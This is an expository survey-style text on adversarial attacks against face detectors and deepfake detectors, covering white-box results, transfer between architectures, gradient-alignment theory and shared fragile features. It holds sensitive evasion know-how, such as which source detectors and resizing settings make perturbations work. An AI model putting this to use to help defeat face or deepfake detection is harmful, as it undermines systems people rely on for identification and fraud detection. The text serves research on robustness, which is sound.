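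Bose and Aarabi had to balance the two terms carefully. With λ = 0.0001, the generator left photos almost unchanged and failed to fool the detector, and with λ = 10, the changes were easy to see. They also found that low-confidence boxes gave the generator a poor training signal, so they trained it only on boxes that the detector scored as at least 70% likely to be faces.

They tested the result on the 600 faces of a cropped version of 300-W. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, the detector found 597 faces in the original photos and 3 in the altered ones. At 0.5, it found 599 and 8. The generator took 1.21 seconds for 1,000 images, excluding training time, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which runs a separate optimisation for each image, took over 6,300 seconds. At the average speed Li and colleagues reported, on different hardware, 1,000 images would take about 4,700 seconds.

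Bose and Aarabi called their attack "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the detector's gradients only during training. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) still uses the term in this sense. A company could therefore train the generator on its own servers and ship it in a photo app that has no copy of the detector. If the detector changed, the company would have to train the generator again.

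Li and colleagues could not find usable code for this method, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description. On 300-W, their version lowered DUQ from 0.64 to 0.06, while their own attack reached −9.07. This comparison may make the generator look much weaker than it is, because its objective has no term for false detections, and hiding 94% of the faces without adding false boxes would give a DUQ of 0.06. On the WIDER images, DUQ stayed at 0.17, so the rebuilt version was probably less effective there. Li and colleagues also say the original generator was trained and tested on the same dataset. If so, the figure of 3 faces in 600 is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar photos.

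### Attacks on the MTCNN cascade

MTCNN makes copies of the photo in several sizes and runs its first network, P-Net, over small windows of each copy. The two later networks examine only the windows that P-Net accepts. To hide a face, an attacker therefore only has to make P-Net reject it. A false detection is harder to create, because a background window has to pass all three networks.

In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) attacked P-Net and a face recogniser together. They changed only the pixels inside a digitally added pair of eyeglass frames, but those pixels could take any colour, so the change was plainly visible. Their loss covered only the windows where P-Net had found a face in the original photo. For one person, P-Net's average face probability was 0.74 without frames, 0.68 with thin frames in random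 colours and 0.42 with thin frames in optimised colours.

Reversing the goal could also raise the detection probability. For one person, large frames in random colours lowered it from 0.83 to 0.54, and optimised colours raised it to 0.87. This helps an attacker who wants the system to detect their face and then mistake them for someone else. The experiment included only five people, with five photos of each for every type of attack.

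These edits were digital, whereas *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues, 2019) used printed patterns attached to a face or a medical mask.

*FaceShield* (Jeong, In and colleagues, 2024) spreads a faint perturbation over the whole photo, computed in 30 steps and changing each colour value by at most 12 out of 255. To block face-swapping, it combines the attack on P-Net with attacks on a face recogniser and on image generators. Resizing was the main obstacle to the P-Net attack. MTCNN shrinks the photo before P-Net processes it, and image libraries can do this in several ways. Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel from a few neighbouring old ones, area resizing averages all the old pixels that the new one covers, and nearest-neighbour resizing copies a single old pixel.

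An earlier attack accounted only for bilinear resizing, while Jeong and colleagues computed their perturbation jointly for bilinear resizing and averaging. The table shows how often MTCNN then failed to detect the face in 3,000 celebrity portraits, with OpenCV as the image library.

| Resizing method | Earlier attack | Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Area (MTCNN's default) | 0.07% | 94.2% |
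| Nearest neighbour | 0.4% | 4.1% |

The earlier attack thus failed almost completely against MTCNN's default setting, even though the attackers had the right weights. Knowing the name of the resizing method isn't enough either, because two libraries can use the same name for different calculations. When Jeong and colleagues used the bilinear setting of a different library, Pillow, their own attack succeeded on only 10.7% of the portraits. A white-box attacker therefore needs the exact code that prepares the image, or has to compute a perturbation that works for several versions of that code.

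### More recent white-box results

Later attacks need fewer steps and smaller changes. Zhu and colleagues limited the change to 8 out of 255 and used at most 10 steps, compared with a limit of 20 and up to 40 steps for Yang and colleagues. Zhu's team tested five detectors, including two with lightweight backbones. Their attack disturbs the features inside the backbone without using the final scores, but its simplest version still steps repeatedly along the sign of the gradient. The table gives F1-scores on WIDER FACE, in per cent.

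| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Simplest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace, MobileNet | 94.0 | 93.8 | 1.4 |
| YOLO5Face, ShuffleNetV2 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| PyramidBox, VGG16 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 1.7 |
| S³FD, VGG16 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 1.6 |
| DSFD, VGG16 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 0.3 |

F1 doesn't separate missed faces from false boxes, but Zhu and colleagues report that YOLO5Face returned no boxes at all.

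An attacker who knows the detector exactly gains little from adding random transformations or averaging to the attack. When Zhu and colleagues randomly transformed the image before each step, a common way to make a perturbation less dependent on one model, S³FD kept an F1-score of 53.0%. With further averaging, the score fell to 3.9%, still above the 1.6% under the simplest attack.

The computing time depends on the size of the detector. In a separate test on video, using an ordinary graphics card, Zhu and colleagues needed about 1.2 seconds per frame for RetinaFace with its small MobileNet backbone and 13.1 seconds for PyramidBox.

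These results don't cover SCRFD, YuNet or detectors built on recent YOLO versions. Those are also neural networks whose gradients an attacker can compute, so there is no obvious reason they would resist, but the size of the effect could differ. Zhu and colleagues expect their method to have little effect on Dlib's older detector, which uses a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. They attribute this to its small number of parameters, but a more direct reason is that it has no backbone, so it lacks the internal features their attack disturbs.

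## How much of the effect survives on a different detector?

In the previous section, the attacker always had the target's gradients. Without them, the attacker has to compute the perturbation on a source detector and hope that it causes the same mistakes in the target. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of transfer by how the source and target differ. In cross-training-dataset transfer, the two are trained on different images. In cross-backbone transfer, only the backbone differs. In cross-model transfer, the detection algorithm differs, for example when the source is a one-stage detector and the target is a two-stage detector.

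For face detectors, changing the backbone seems to weaken an attack at least as much as changing the algorithm, although one might expect a change of algorithm to weaken it more.

### The same architecture with different weights

For their gray-box test, Li and colleagues computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN detectors with VGG16 and ResNet-101 backbones, trained on WIDER FACE, and applied them to versions also trained on FDDB. The table compares the resulting data utility quality (DUQ) with the white-box results.

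| Backbone | White-box: clean | White-box: attacked | Gray-box: clean | Gray-box: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.81 | −4.89 | 0.84 | −2.11 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.82 | −7.98 | 0.91 | −1.85 |

DUQ fell about half as much as in the white-box case for VGG16, and about a third as much for ResNet-101. These drops were still enough to ruin the output, because a DUQ of −2.11 requires at least 211 false boxes for every 100 real faces. Li and colleagues gave no average precision for this test, so it is unclear how many faces the attack hid.

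The gray-box attack differed from the white-box one in its update rule:

z_{t+1} = z_t + γ_t · (∇L(z_t) + n_t),

where γ_t is the step size and n_t is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero, drawn afresh at every step. The gradient depends on the source's exact weights, so a perturbation that follows it precisely may exploit details that a retrained detector doesn't share. The noise pushes each step slightly off course, and Li and colleagues expected this to make the perturbation less dependent on those weights.

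Their results don't show whether the noise helped. They published no scores for the same attack without noise on the retrained detectors, so the plain attack might have worked just as well or better. They also didn't report how much noise they added.

The noise may not have mattered, because most of it cancels out over many steps. If the gradient keeps the same direction for 100 steps, its contribution to the perturbation grows 100-fold, while the sum of 100 independent noise terms is typically only ten times as large as one of them.

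In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 image classifier and applied them to eight separately trained classifiers, one of which was also a ResNet-50. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not improve transfer at any noise level they tried. Adding noise to the source network's weights before computing each gradient raised the success rate against the other ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 60.6%, and also raised it against all seven other architectures.

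Noise in the weights also changes the gradient, but in a structured way. If the weights change by a small amount e, the gradient changes by roughly J · e, where the matrix J describes how the gradient responds to each weight. The noise is therefore largest in the directions in which the gradients of slightly different networks differ. Noise added directly to the gradient changes every pixel independently, which is not how the gradients of two versions of a network differ. These experiments cover only classifiers, but they suggest that the noise contributed little to the gray-box result for face detectors.

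A perturbation can also transfer well between two versions of a detector without any noise. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) introduced DAG, an attack on general object detectors. Its targets included Faster R-CNN with VGG16 and with ZFNet, an older backbone. The training photos came from the 2007 and 2012 editions of the Pascal VOC benchmark. The table gives mean average precision (AP averaged over all object classes) in per cent.

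| Backbone | Source's photos | Target's photos | Clean | After transfer | White-box on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 2007 | 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 48.05 | 3.36 |
| VGG16 | 2007 and 2012 | 2007 | 69.14 | 31.84 | 5.92 |
| ZFNet | 2007 | 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 22.15 | 1.95 |
| ZFNet | 2007 and 2012 | 2007 | 58.70 | 13.14 | 3.61 |
| ZFNet | 2012 | 2007 | 58.70 | 30.41 | 3.61 |

In the VGG16 rows, the transferred perturbation did 35% and 59% as much damage as a white-box attack on the same target. In the ZFNet rows, the range is 51% to 83%. Two of the ZFNet rows have the same target, which was trained on the 2007 photos. A perturbation from a source also trained on those photos lowered the target's precision to 13.14%, while one from a source trained only on 2012 photos lowered it to 30.41%. The shared photos probably explain part of this gap, although the first source also had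 more training data overall.

The face experiment resembles the rows in which the target was trained on all the source's photos plus some extra ones. Transfer in those rows was weaker than in the opposite direction. But the extra photos made up a much smaller share in the face experiment, where FDDB adds only 5,171 faces to WIDER FACE's nearly 400,000, not all of which are for training. Li and colleagues found visible differences between features inside the two VGG16 versions, which confirms that the weights had changed. But they showed only two of 512 feature channels, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the weights changed.

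They also did not state whether the versions trained with FDDB started from the weights of the originals. If so, each pair would be more alike than two detectors trained separately. Gubri and colleagues' results give an idea of how much less effective an attack might be against a detector trained from scratch. With changes of up to 4 out of 255 allowed in each colour value, only 45.3% of perturbations transferred between two separately trained ResNet-50 networks, even though both had learned from the same image collection.

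### One source, other architectures

Li and colleagues also applied each detector's white-box perturbations to the three other detectors in their study, this time without adding gradient noise. Each row is a source detector, and the entries are DUQ scores.

| Source | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | PyramidBox, ResNet-50 | S³FD, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
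| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | −4.98 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.66 | −7.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| PyramidBox, ResNet-50 | 0.71 | 0.74 | −19.18 | 0.78 |
| S³FD, VGG16 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −9.40 |

DUQ stayed above zero for every transferred perturbation, so the huge surplus of false detections disappeared when the target changed. Li and colleagues concluded that the perturbations barely carry over to other detectors. Their conclusion fits the two ResNet sources, which lowered the other detectors' scores by only 0.03 to 0.15. PyramidBox's score, for instance, fell from 0.92 to 0.89 when the source was Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101.

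Attacks made on the two VGG16 detectors lowered the scores of other detectors by 0.21 to 0.79. The largest drop occurred when an attack made on S³FD was used against the two-stage VGG16 detector, whose score fell from 0.81 to 0.02. These two detectors share a backbone but have different designs. In the opposite direction, S³FD's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.42.

A shared backbone can't explain the whole pattern, because the VGG16 sources also affected the ResNet targets. PyramidBox fell from 0.92 to 0.32 under perturbations from S³FD. The VGG16 sources did better even though they changed the images slightly less. In the white-box test, their altered images had an SSIM of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the ResNet detectors.

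The strength of a white-box attack also poorly predicts how well it transfers. PyramidBox scored −19.18 under perturbations generated against it, by far the lowest white-box score, but the same perturbations lowered the other detectors' scores by no more than 0.10.

In the gray-box experiment, Li and colleagues also swapped the noisy perturbations between the two backbones. Perturbations from the VGG16 detector lowered the retrained ResNet-101 detector from 0.91 to 0.72, and those from ResNet-101 lowered the retrained VGG16 detector from 0.84 to 0.78. Both drops were less than half the size of the corresponding drops in the table above. The targets had changed as well as the attack, so these results don't prove that the noise weakened transfer, but they give no sign that noise helps when the backbones differ.

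### Five detectors and three backbones

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 with five single-stage detectors. They used the version of their FacePoison attack that includes random transformations and averaging. The table gives F1-scores in per cent. RetinaFace had a small MobileNet backbone, YOLO5Face had ShuffleNetV2, and the other three had VGG16.

| Source | RetinaFace | YOLO5Face | PyramidBox | DSFD | S³FD |
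|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 94.0 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| RetinaFace | 0.6 | 89.8 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| YOLO5Face | 84.2 | 0.3 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| PyramidBox | 76.8 | 72.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| DSFD | 70.6 | 70.3 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| S³FD | 66.9 | 77.3 | 20.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |

Perturbations lowered F1 to between 0.3% and 5.0% when the source and target were the same detector. Those transferred among the three VGG16 detectors were nearly as effective, lowering F1 to between 2.9% and 20.9%. An attacker who has S³FD can therefore disable DSFD almost completely without knowing its weights or its exact design.

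DSFD even did slightly worse under perturbations generated on PyramidBox than under those generated on DSFD itself. This is possible because the version of FacePoison in this test is not the strongest white-box attack on DSFD.

Perturbations from the VGG16 sources had a moderate effect on the two lightweight detectors, which still scored 66.9% to 77.3%. If the detectors reported no false boxes, they still found 50% to 63% of the faces, compared with 89% and 97% on clean images. If they did report false boxes, they found more faces than that. The perturbations would protect some faces in a photo collection, but nobody could rely on them to protect a particular face.

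Perturbations generated on a lightweight detector had little effect on any other detector. Scores stayed at 84.2% and 89.8% when the target was the other lightweight detector, and at 96.4% or more when the target was a VGG16 detector.

### Does the source's size or its backbone matter?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that RetinaFace and YOLO5Face transfer poorly because they are lightweight compared with the targets. Their table isn't enough to test this idea, because size and backbone vary together. All three heavy detectors use VGG16, and each lightweight detector has a backbone that no other detector in the study uses. Separating the effects of size and backbone would require a heavy source without VGG16, or two lightweight detectors with the same backbone.

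Attacks built on PyramidBox left S³FD with an F1-score of 8.3% and YOLO5Face with 72.2%. The source detector was the same in both cases, so its size does not explain why transfer among the VGG16 detectors was so strong. The obvious difference is that S³FD, unlike YOLO5Face, shares PyramidBox's VGG16 backbone. The three VGG16 detectors probably have other things in common, since all of them are single-stage face detectors, and Zhu and colleagues attacked S³FD and DSFD at the same three layers.

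Size could still help explain the results for targets with a different backbone. Perturbations from VGG16 sources lowered the lightweight detectors' scores by 17 to 28 points, while perturbations from one lightweight detector lowered another's by only 9 or 10. None of these pairs share a backbone, so something other than a shared backbone must make the VGG16 detectors better sources.

The 2019 results suggest that heaviness alone does not make a network a good source, since ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are far from lightweight and both were poor sources. Research on classifiers also counts against the size explanation. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found that among accurate networks, those with fewer parameters tended to be better sources. For example, perturbations from ResNet-18 fooled a VGG13 classifier 58.0% of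 the time, compared with 41.6% for those from the much deeper ResNet-101. There were exceptions, and the lightweight face detectors may be smaller than any network for which the rule holds.

Wu and colleagues also found that attacks made on inaccurate networks transfer poorly. This might apply to RetinaFace, whose clean F1-score was about four points below the others. But YOLO5Face was as accurate as the VGG16 detectors, and attacks made on it transferred as badly as those made on RetinaFace.

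VGG networks may be especially good sources of transferable perturbations. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that perturbations from VGG16 and VGG19 transferred best, whichever attack method produced them. The suggested reason is that VGG consists of plain convolutions, which later networks also build on, so a perturbation computed on VGG would exploit an operation that most of its targets share. This fits both sets of results for face detectors.

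Wu and colleagues, however, found the opposite. Attacks made on either their VGG13 or VGG16 classifier fooled the other about 91% of the time, but these two classifiers were the worst sources for every ResNet and DenseNet target. Both used batch normalisation, which rescales features inside the network and is not part of the original VGG design. This might explain the disagreement, but neither study tested it. So a detector described as "VGG" is not necessarily a good source.

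The closest thing to a direct test of whether a shared backbone helps transfer is PyramidBox, which the two teams used with different backbones. Both attacked S³FD with a VGG16 backbone. In 2019, perturbations from PyramidBox with ResNet-50 hardly affected S³FD, lowering its DUQ from 0.88 to 0.78. In 2024, perturbations from PyramidBox with VGG16 lowered its F1-score from 98.0% to 8.3%. This is consistent with a shared backbone helping transfer, but the teams also used different attacks, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to the backbone.

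### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

A DUQ cannot be converted into an F1-score, or the reverse. If there were 100 real faces, the DUQ of 0.02 in the 2019 table could come from a detector that found two faces and reported no false boxes, which gives an F1-score of 3.9%, or from one that found 81 faces and reported 79 false boxes, which gives 62%. Likewise, an F1-score of 8.3% could come from about four faces found and no false boxes, which gives a DUQ of 0.04, or from 100 faces found and some 2,200 false boxes, which gives a DUQ of about −21.

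The limits on the perturbation also differ. Zhu and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 steps. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a mean squared error about 20 times the 2019 limit, so some of the stronger transfer in 2024 may come from larger changes to the image.

The attacks also targeted different parts of the network. The 2019 attack targeted the final scores, which come from the last layers, and these differ between detector designs. FacePoison disturbs the backbone's features directly, so it should benefit more than the 2019 attack when two detectors share a backbone. The test images were also different.

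A fall of 0.79 in DUQ can't be compared with a fall of 78 points in F1. Comparisons within each table are safer, because the attack and the images stay the same. In both tables, attacks transferred best between detectors with VGG16 backbones. Attacks built on VGG16 detectors also transferred better to other backbones than attacks built on the remaining detectors did.

### Transfer can work in only one direction

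A perturbation may transfer well from detector A to detector B but poorly from B to A. In the 2019 experiment, perturbations made on S³FD lowered PyramidBox's DUQ by 0.60, while those made on PyramidBox lowered S³FD's by 0.10. In 2024, perturbations made on DSFD lowered YOLO5Face's F1-score by 28 points, while those made on YOLO5Face lowered DSFD's by 0.3 points.

Wu and colleagues observed the same asymmetry between classifiers. Perturbations from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG13 58.7% of the time, and those from VGG13 fooled DenseNet-121 15.9% of the time. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 19.1%, but its table lists that number for a simpler one-step attack.) They pointed out that similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions.

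Transfer must also depend on how well perturbations from a given source generalise and how easily a given target is disturbed. The 2024 results show signs of both. The source made a difference for RetinaFace, which did worse under perturbations from VGG16 sources than under those from YOLO5Face. YOLO5Face's perturbations took about 10 points off RetinaFace but less than 2 off any VGG16 detector, which suggests that RetinaFace is the easier target.

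The 2017 study of object detectors found that transfer was asymmetric even between two versions of one architecture. In its VGG16 results, attacks built on the version trained on more photos did more damage to the other version than attacks in the opposite direction. Both versions had the same backbone and detector design, so neither can explain the difference.

Attacks on other kinds of detectors can also transfer much better in one direction than the other. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns confined to one area, against pedestrian detectors. Patches computed on D-DETR, a detector built on a transformer (a different type of neural network), fooled several YOLO versions about 74% of the time. Patches computed on the YOLO versions fooled D-DETR between 16% and 62% of the time, and the two-stage Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time.

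Such results do not establish that one type of network is always the better source. Mamede and colleagues used 60 deepfake detectors to compare convolutional networks with transformers, pretraining on faces with pretraining on general photos, and broad training sets with narrow ones, each under two attack methods. None of the six comparisons showed a reliable advantage for either side. The study included no detectors with VGG, MobileNet or ShuffleNet, so it does not address the pattern among face detectors.

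Because transfer is asymmetric, an attacker's choice of source model matters even when nothing is known about the target. Judging by the face detector results, S³FD with VGG16 would be a better first choice than RetinaFace with MobileNet. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that perturbations transferred almost perfectly between networks of the same family but often much worse to other families. The paper therefore proposes that an attacker who can query a black-box model send it perturbations computed on several known architectures, then infer the model's architecture from which ones work best. If this succeeded, the attack would be close to a gray-box one.

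Transfer also depends on the attack used. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), perturbations computed only on YOLOv8x, a large single-stage detector, fooled Faster R-CNN 80% of the time, RetinaNet 84% and a detector based on the Swin Transformer 74%. The older DAG attack reached 16% in the same comparison. These are general object detectors, but given this gap, weak transfer from a single source, as in the 2019 face experiment, may reflect the limits of one attack method more than differences between the detectors.

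## Why does an attack weaken as the attacker knows less?

An attacker who lacks the target's weights has to follow the gradient of a different network. The attack works only to the extent that this gradient points the same way as the target's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this relationship for classifiers, and the calculation applies to any network with gradients, including face detectors.

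### The angle between two gradients

Let ℓ be the target's loss, a number that rises as the target makes more errors, and let g_T be the gradient of that loss for the image x. For a small perturbation z, the loss changes almost linearly:

ℓ(x + z) ≈ ℓ(x) + g_T · z.

The attacker doesn't know g_T, but can compute the source's gradient g_S and take a step of length e along it, so that z = e · g_S / ‖g_S‖. Substituting this into the formula gives

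increase in loss ≈ e · (g_S · g_T) / ‖g_S‖ = e · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In the white-box setting, the source is the target, so the cosine is 1 and the increase is e · ‖g_T‖. No other step of the same length can do better. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose a face detector gives a face a raw score of 2, which is a confidence of 0.88, and a white-box step would lower that score by 4. The table shows the effect of the same step at smaller cosines.

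| Cosine | Fall in raw score | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.0009 (random noise) | 0.004 | 0.88 |

At a cosine of 0.05, the attacker needs a step ten times as long just to lower the face's score to the threshold of 0.5.

The last row follows from the size of the image. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is zero on average, and its magnitude is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of colour values. A 640 × 640 colour image has 1,228,800 values, so the typical magnitude is 0.0009. Random noise therefore has about 1/1,100 of the white-box effect, and half the time it makes the face easier to detect. This is why noise did almost nothing to the face detectors in the earlier tests. Even a cosine of 0.05 is 55 times what an attacker would typically get by chance.

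The formula changes slightly under an L∞ limit, because the best step changes every value by the full amount allowed and only the signs of the source's gradient matter. If those signs match the target's on pixels that hold 55% of the target's total gradient and differ on the other 45%, the transferred step has 10% of the white-box effect.

The cosine between two detectors' gradients is the same whichever one is the target, but the increase in loss also depends on the length of the target's gradient. A target with a long gradient is easier to disturb from any source, which is one reason attacks can transfer better from one face detector to another than in reverse. Demontis and colleagues found that weakly regularised classifiers, whose training did little to keep the learned function smooth, had longer gradients and were easier to fool than strongly regularised ones of the same type. Gradient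 length is less reliable for comparing different types of classifier. In one of their tests, a logistic classifier had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

A third factor is the smoothness of the source model's loss surface. If the surface is irregular, the attacker may climb a peak that exists only because of the particular photos the source was trained on. A network trained on other photos of the same kind would lack that peak. Attacks built on smooth, strongly regularised sources therefore transferred better on average, even when those sources had only a fifth of the usual training data.

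To test this explanation, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, training each target on 5,900 images and each source on 5,900 different ones. The higher the cosine between two classifiers, the closer the transferred attack came to the white-box error rate. Android malware detectors showed the same pattern. The study also includes face photos, but only for attacks that corrupt the training data. In a separate test with small networks, *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine predicted transfer almost perfectly.

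### Where the linear picture fails

Larger networks fit the theory less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The mean cosine between the gradients of two different networks was 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were close to perpendicular. They were still more aligned than chance, which would give about 0.003 for the 224 × 224 pixel images these networks usually take.

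The perturbations still transferred if they were large enough. Liu and colleagues used 100 photos that all five networks classified correctly, and the table shows how many of the perturbed photos the networks still classified correctly. The typical change is the root mean square change in pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Change to the image | Typical change | Still correct on other networks |
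|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation | 1.2–1.6 | 84–100% |
| Large perturbation | 22.5–23.8 | 5–39% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 67–86% |

The large perturbations were about 18 times the size of the small ones. At a cosine of 0.02, the linear formula predicts that the large ones would move another network about a third as far as the small ones moved the source (18 × 0.02 = 0.36). That would probably leave many photos correctly classified, yet the networks misclassified 61% to 95%. Size alone explains part of this, because noise of the same strength caused errors on 14% to 33%.

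Liu and colleagues looked for the rest of the explanation in the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in image space where a classifier's answer changes. For a photo of an anemone fish, they plotted the boundaries of all five networks on a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The boundaries nearly coincided, and all of them were closer to the photo along the gradient than along the random direction. Even moving backward along the gradient, which should increase VGG-16's confidence in the right answer, reached the boundary sooner than moving in the random direction. The gradient had changed direction along the way, so the linear formula no longer applied.

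VGG-16 also had a small region close to the original photo where it gave wrong answers, which the other networks lacked. A small perturbation that lands in such a region fools only VGG-16, while a large one can cross the outer boundary that the networks share. Liu and colleagues mapped these regions for only one photo, but the pattern fits their results for small and large perturbations.

The angle between two networks' gradients is also a limited measure because it compares only the steepest directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations could each fool a network on the same image. For one pair of networks, an average of 44 perturbations fooled the source, and 25 of these also fooled the target. For another pair, the figures were 15 and 2. Many of the same perturbations can therefore fool two networks even if their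 gradients point in quite different directions.

The average cosine can be misleading. *FlyHack* (2026) measured gradients and transfer among models of motion vision, some ordinary convolutional networks and others built to follow the wiring of a fly's visual system. Convolutional networks of the same size had a mean cosine of −0.08, so under the linear formula attacks should slightly help the target on average. With a fixed limit on the perturbation, attacks still transferred between them 50% of the time, compared with 61% between the fly models, whose mean cosine was 0.14. When the perturbations were only just large enough to fool the source, attacks transferred more often between the convolutional networks (29%) than between the fly models (15%).

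*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) raises the related objection that the cosine counts every pixel as active, including the many that barely affect the output of networks hardened against attacks.

In face detection, the target also places and ranks its boxes differently from the source, so a step may miss the box that matters most in the target. A face whose score falls only to 0.51 remains in the output, so the share of hidden faces can drop to nearly zero while the cosine is still well above zero.

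### Fragile features that networks share

The gradient account describes how two networks must resemble each other for an attack to transfer, but it doesn't explain why separately trained networks would resemble each other more than chance would predict. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this resemblance comes from the training data.

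They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all images. The feature is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation within the permitted limit:

E[min_z y · f(x + z)] > 0.

A feature can distinguish faces from background reliably and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. Suppose 10,000 pixels are each one step brighter than average (out of 255) in photos of faces and one step darker in other photos, with independent random variation of about 20 steps. A single pixel reveals almost nothing, but the average over all 10,000 varies by only 20/√10,000 = 0.2 steps, so it separates faces from background almost perfectly. An attacker can reverse this signal by darkening every pixel in a face photo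 by two steps, which is too small a change for anyone to see.

Standard training rewards a network for using any signal that predicts the label, including fragile ones. Two networks trained on similar photos are therefore likely to learn the same fragile signals, even if their architectures differ, and a perturbation that reverses one of these signals will mislead both.

To show that such features exist in real photos, Ilyas and colleagues chose a different class for each photo in a training set, added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier assign the photo to that class, and gave the photo the new label. To a person, the resulting set looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained only on these photos correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photos from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. The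 figure was 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet.

Part of this success might come from visible features that the perturbation strengthened slightly. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found it could account for a small part of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment avoids the problem by choosing each new label with a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. Visible features are then misleading, and a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing on ordinary photos. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

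Ilyas and colleagues used the fixed-rule photos, made with a ResNet-50, to train networks of five architectures. The architectures that learned most from these photos were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's perturbations. This is consistent with transfer depending on shared fragile features, but it is only a correlation from a small sample.

Preetum Nakkiran showed that the theory doesn't cover every attack. He constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network can't learn a useful classifier from them, so some perturbations exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and it fits their account of transfer, since perturbations with no shared feature should not fool other networks.

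Later papers have modified the theory. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make them less strange than they look. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that for attacks to transfer, two networks must learn the same features and also arrange them similarly. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions has to let them overlap, so an attack can use one feature to disturb another. When correlations in the training data led separately trained networks to similar arrangements, 98% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when the correlations were weaker and only between pairs of features, and 5% when there were none.

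Transfer should be strongest when several detectors depend on the same fragile signal. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Fragile Reconstruction*. They attacked three methods for recognising images made by diffusion models, the usual type of image generator. All three pass the image through part of a generator and measure how well it reproduces the image. With changes of up to 8 out of 255, white-box attacks reduced accuracy to nearly 0%. When the attacker knew neither the method nor the training data, accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing.

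Half of the test images were real and half synthetic, so a detector that gives every image the same verdict scores exactly 50%. AEROBLADE, one of the three methods, scored 50.00% with no variation across training sets, which suggests that it did this. The transferred attack seems to have masked the signal that detectors rely on, a less complete effect than that of the white-box attack, which reversed nearly every verdict.

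### Sixty deepfake detectors

Neither theory quantifies how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. The most carefully controlled measurement comes from Mamede and colleagues' study of 60 deepfake detectors (not face detectors), which includes 3,540 pairs of different source and target detectors.

Half of the detectors started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and half from networks pretrained on face recognition. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector on swapped faces, re-enacted faces (in which one person's expressions drive another's face), fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four. They used each detector to alter 2,000 fakes with two attacks, changing pixel values by up to 8 out of 255. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW-EOT makes small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale and adds noise to the image while computing the perturbation, so that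 the result does not depend on the exact position of each pixel.

AutoAttack and CW-EOT both succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector used to compute them. Their mean success rates against the other 59 detectors were 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT.

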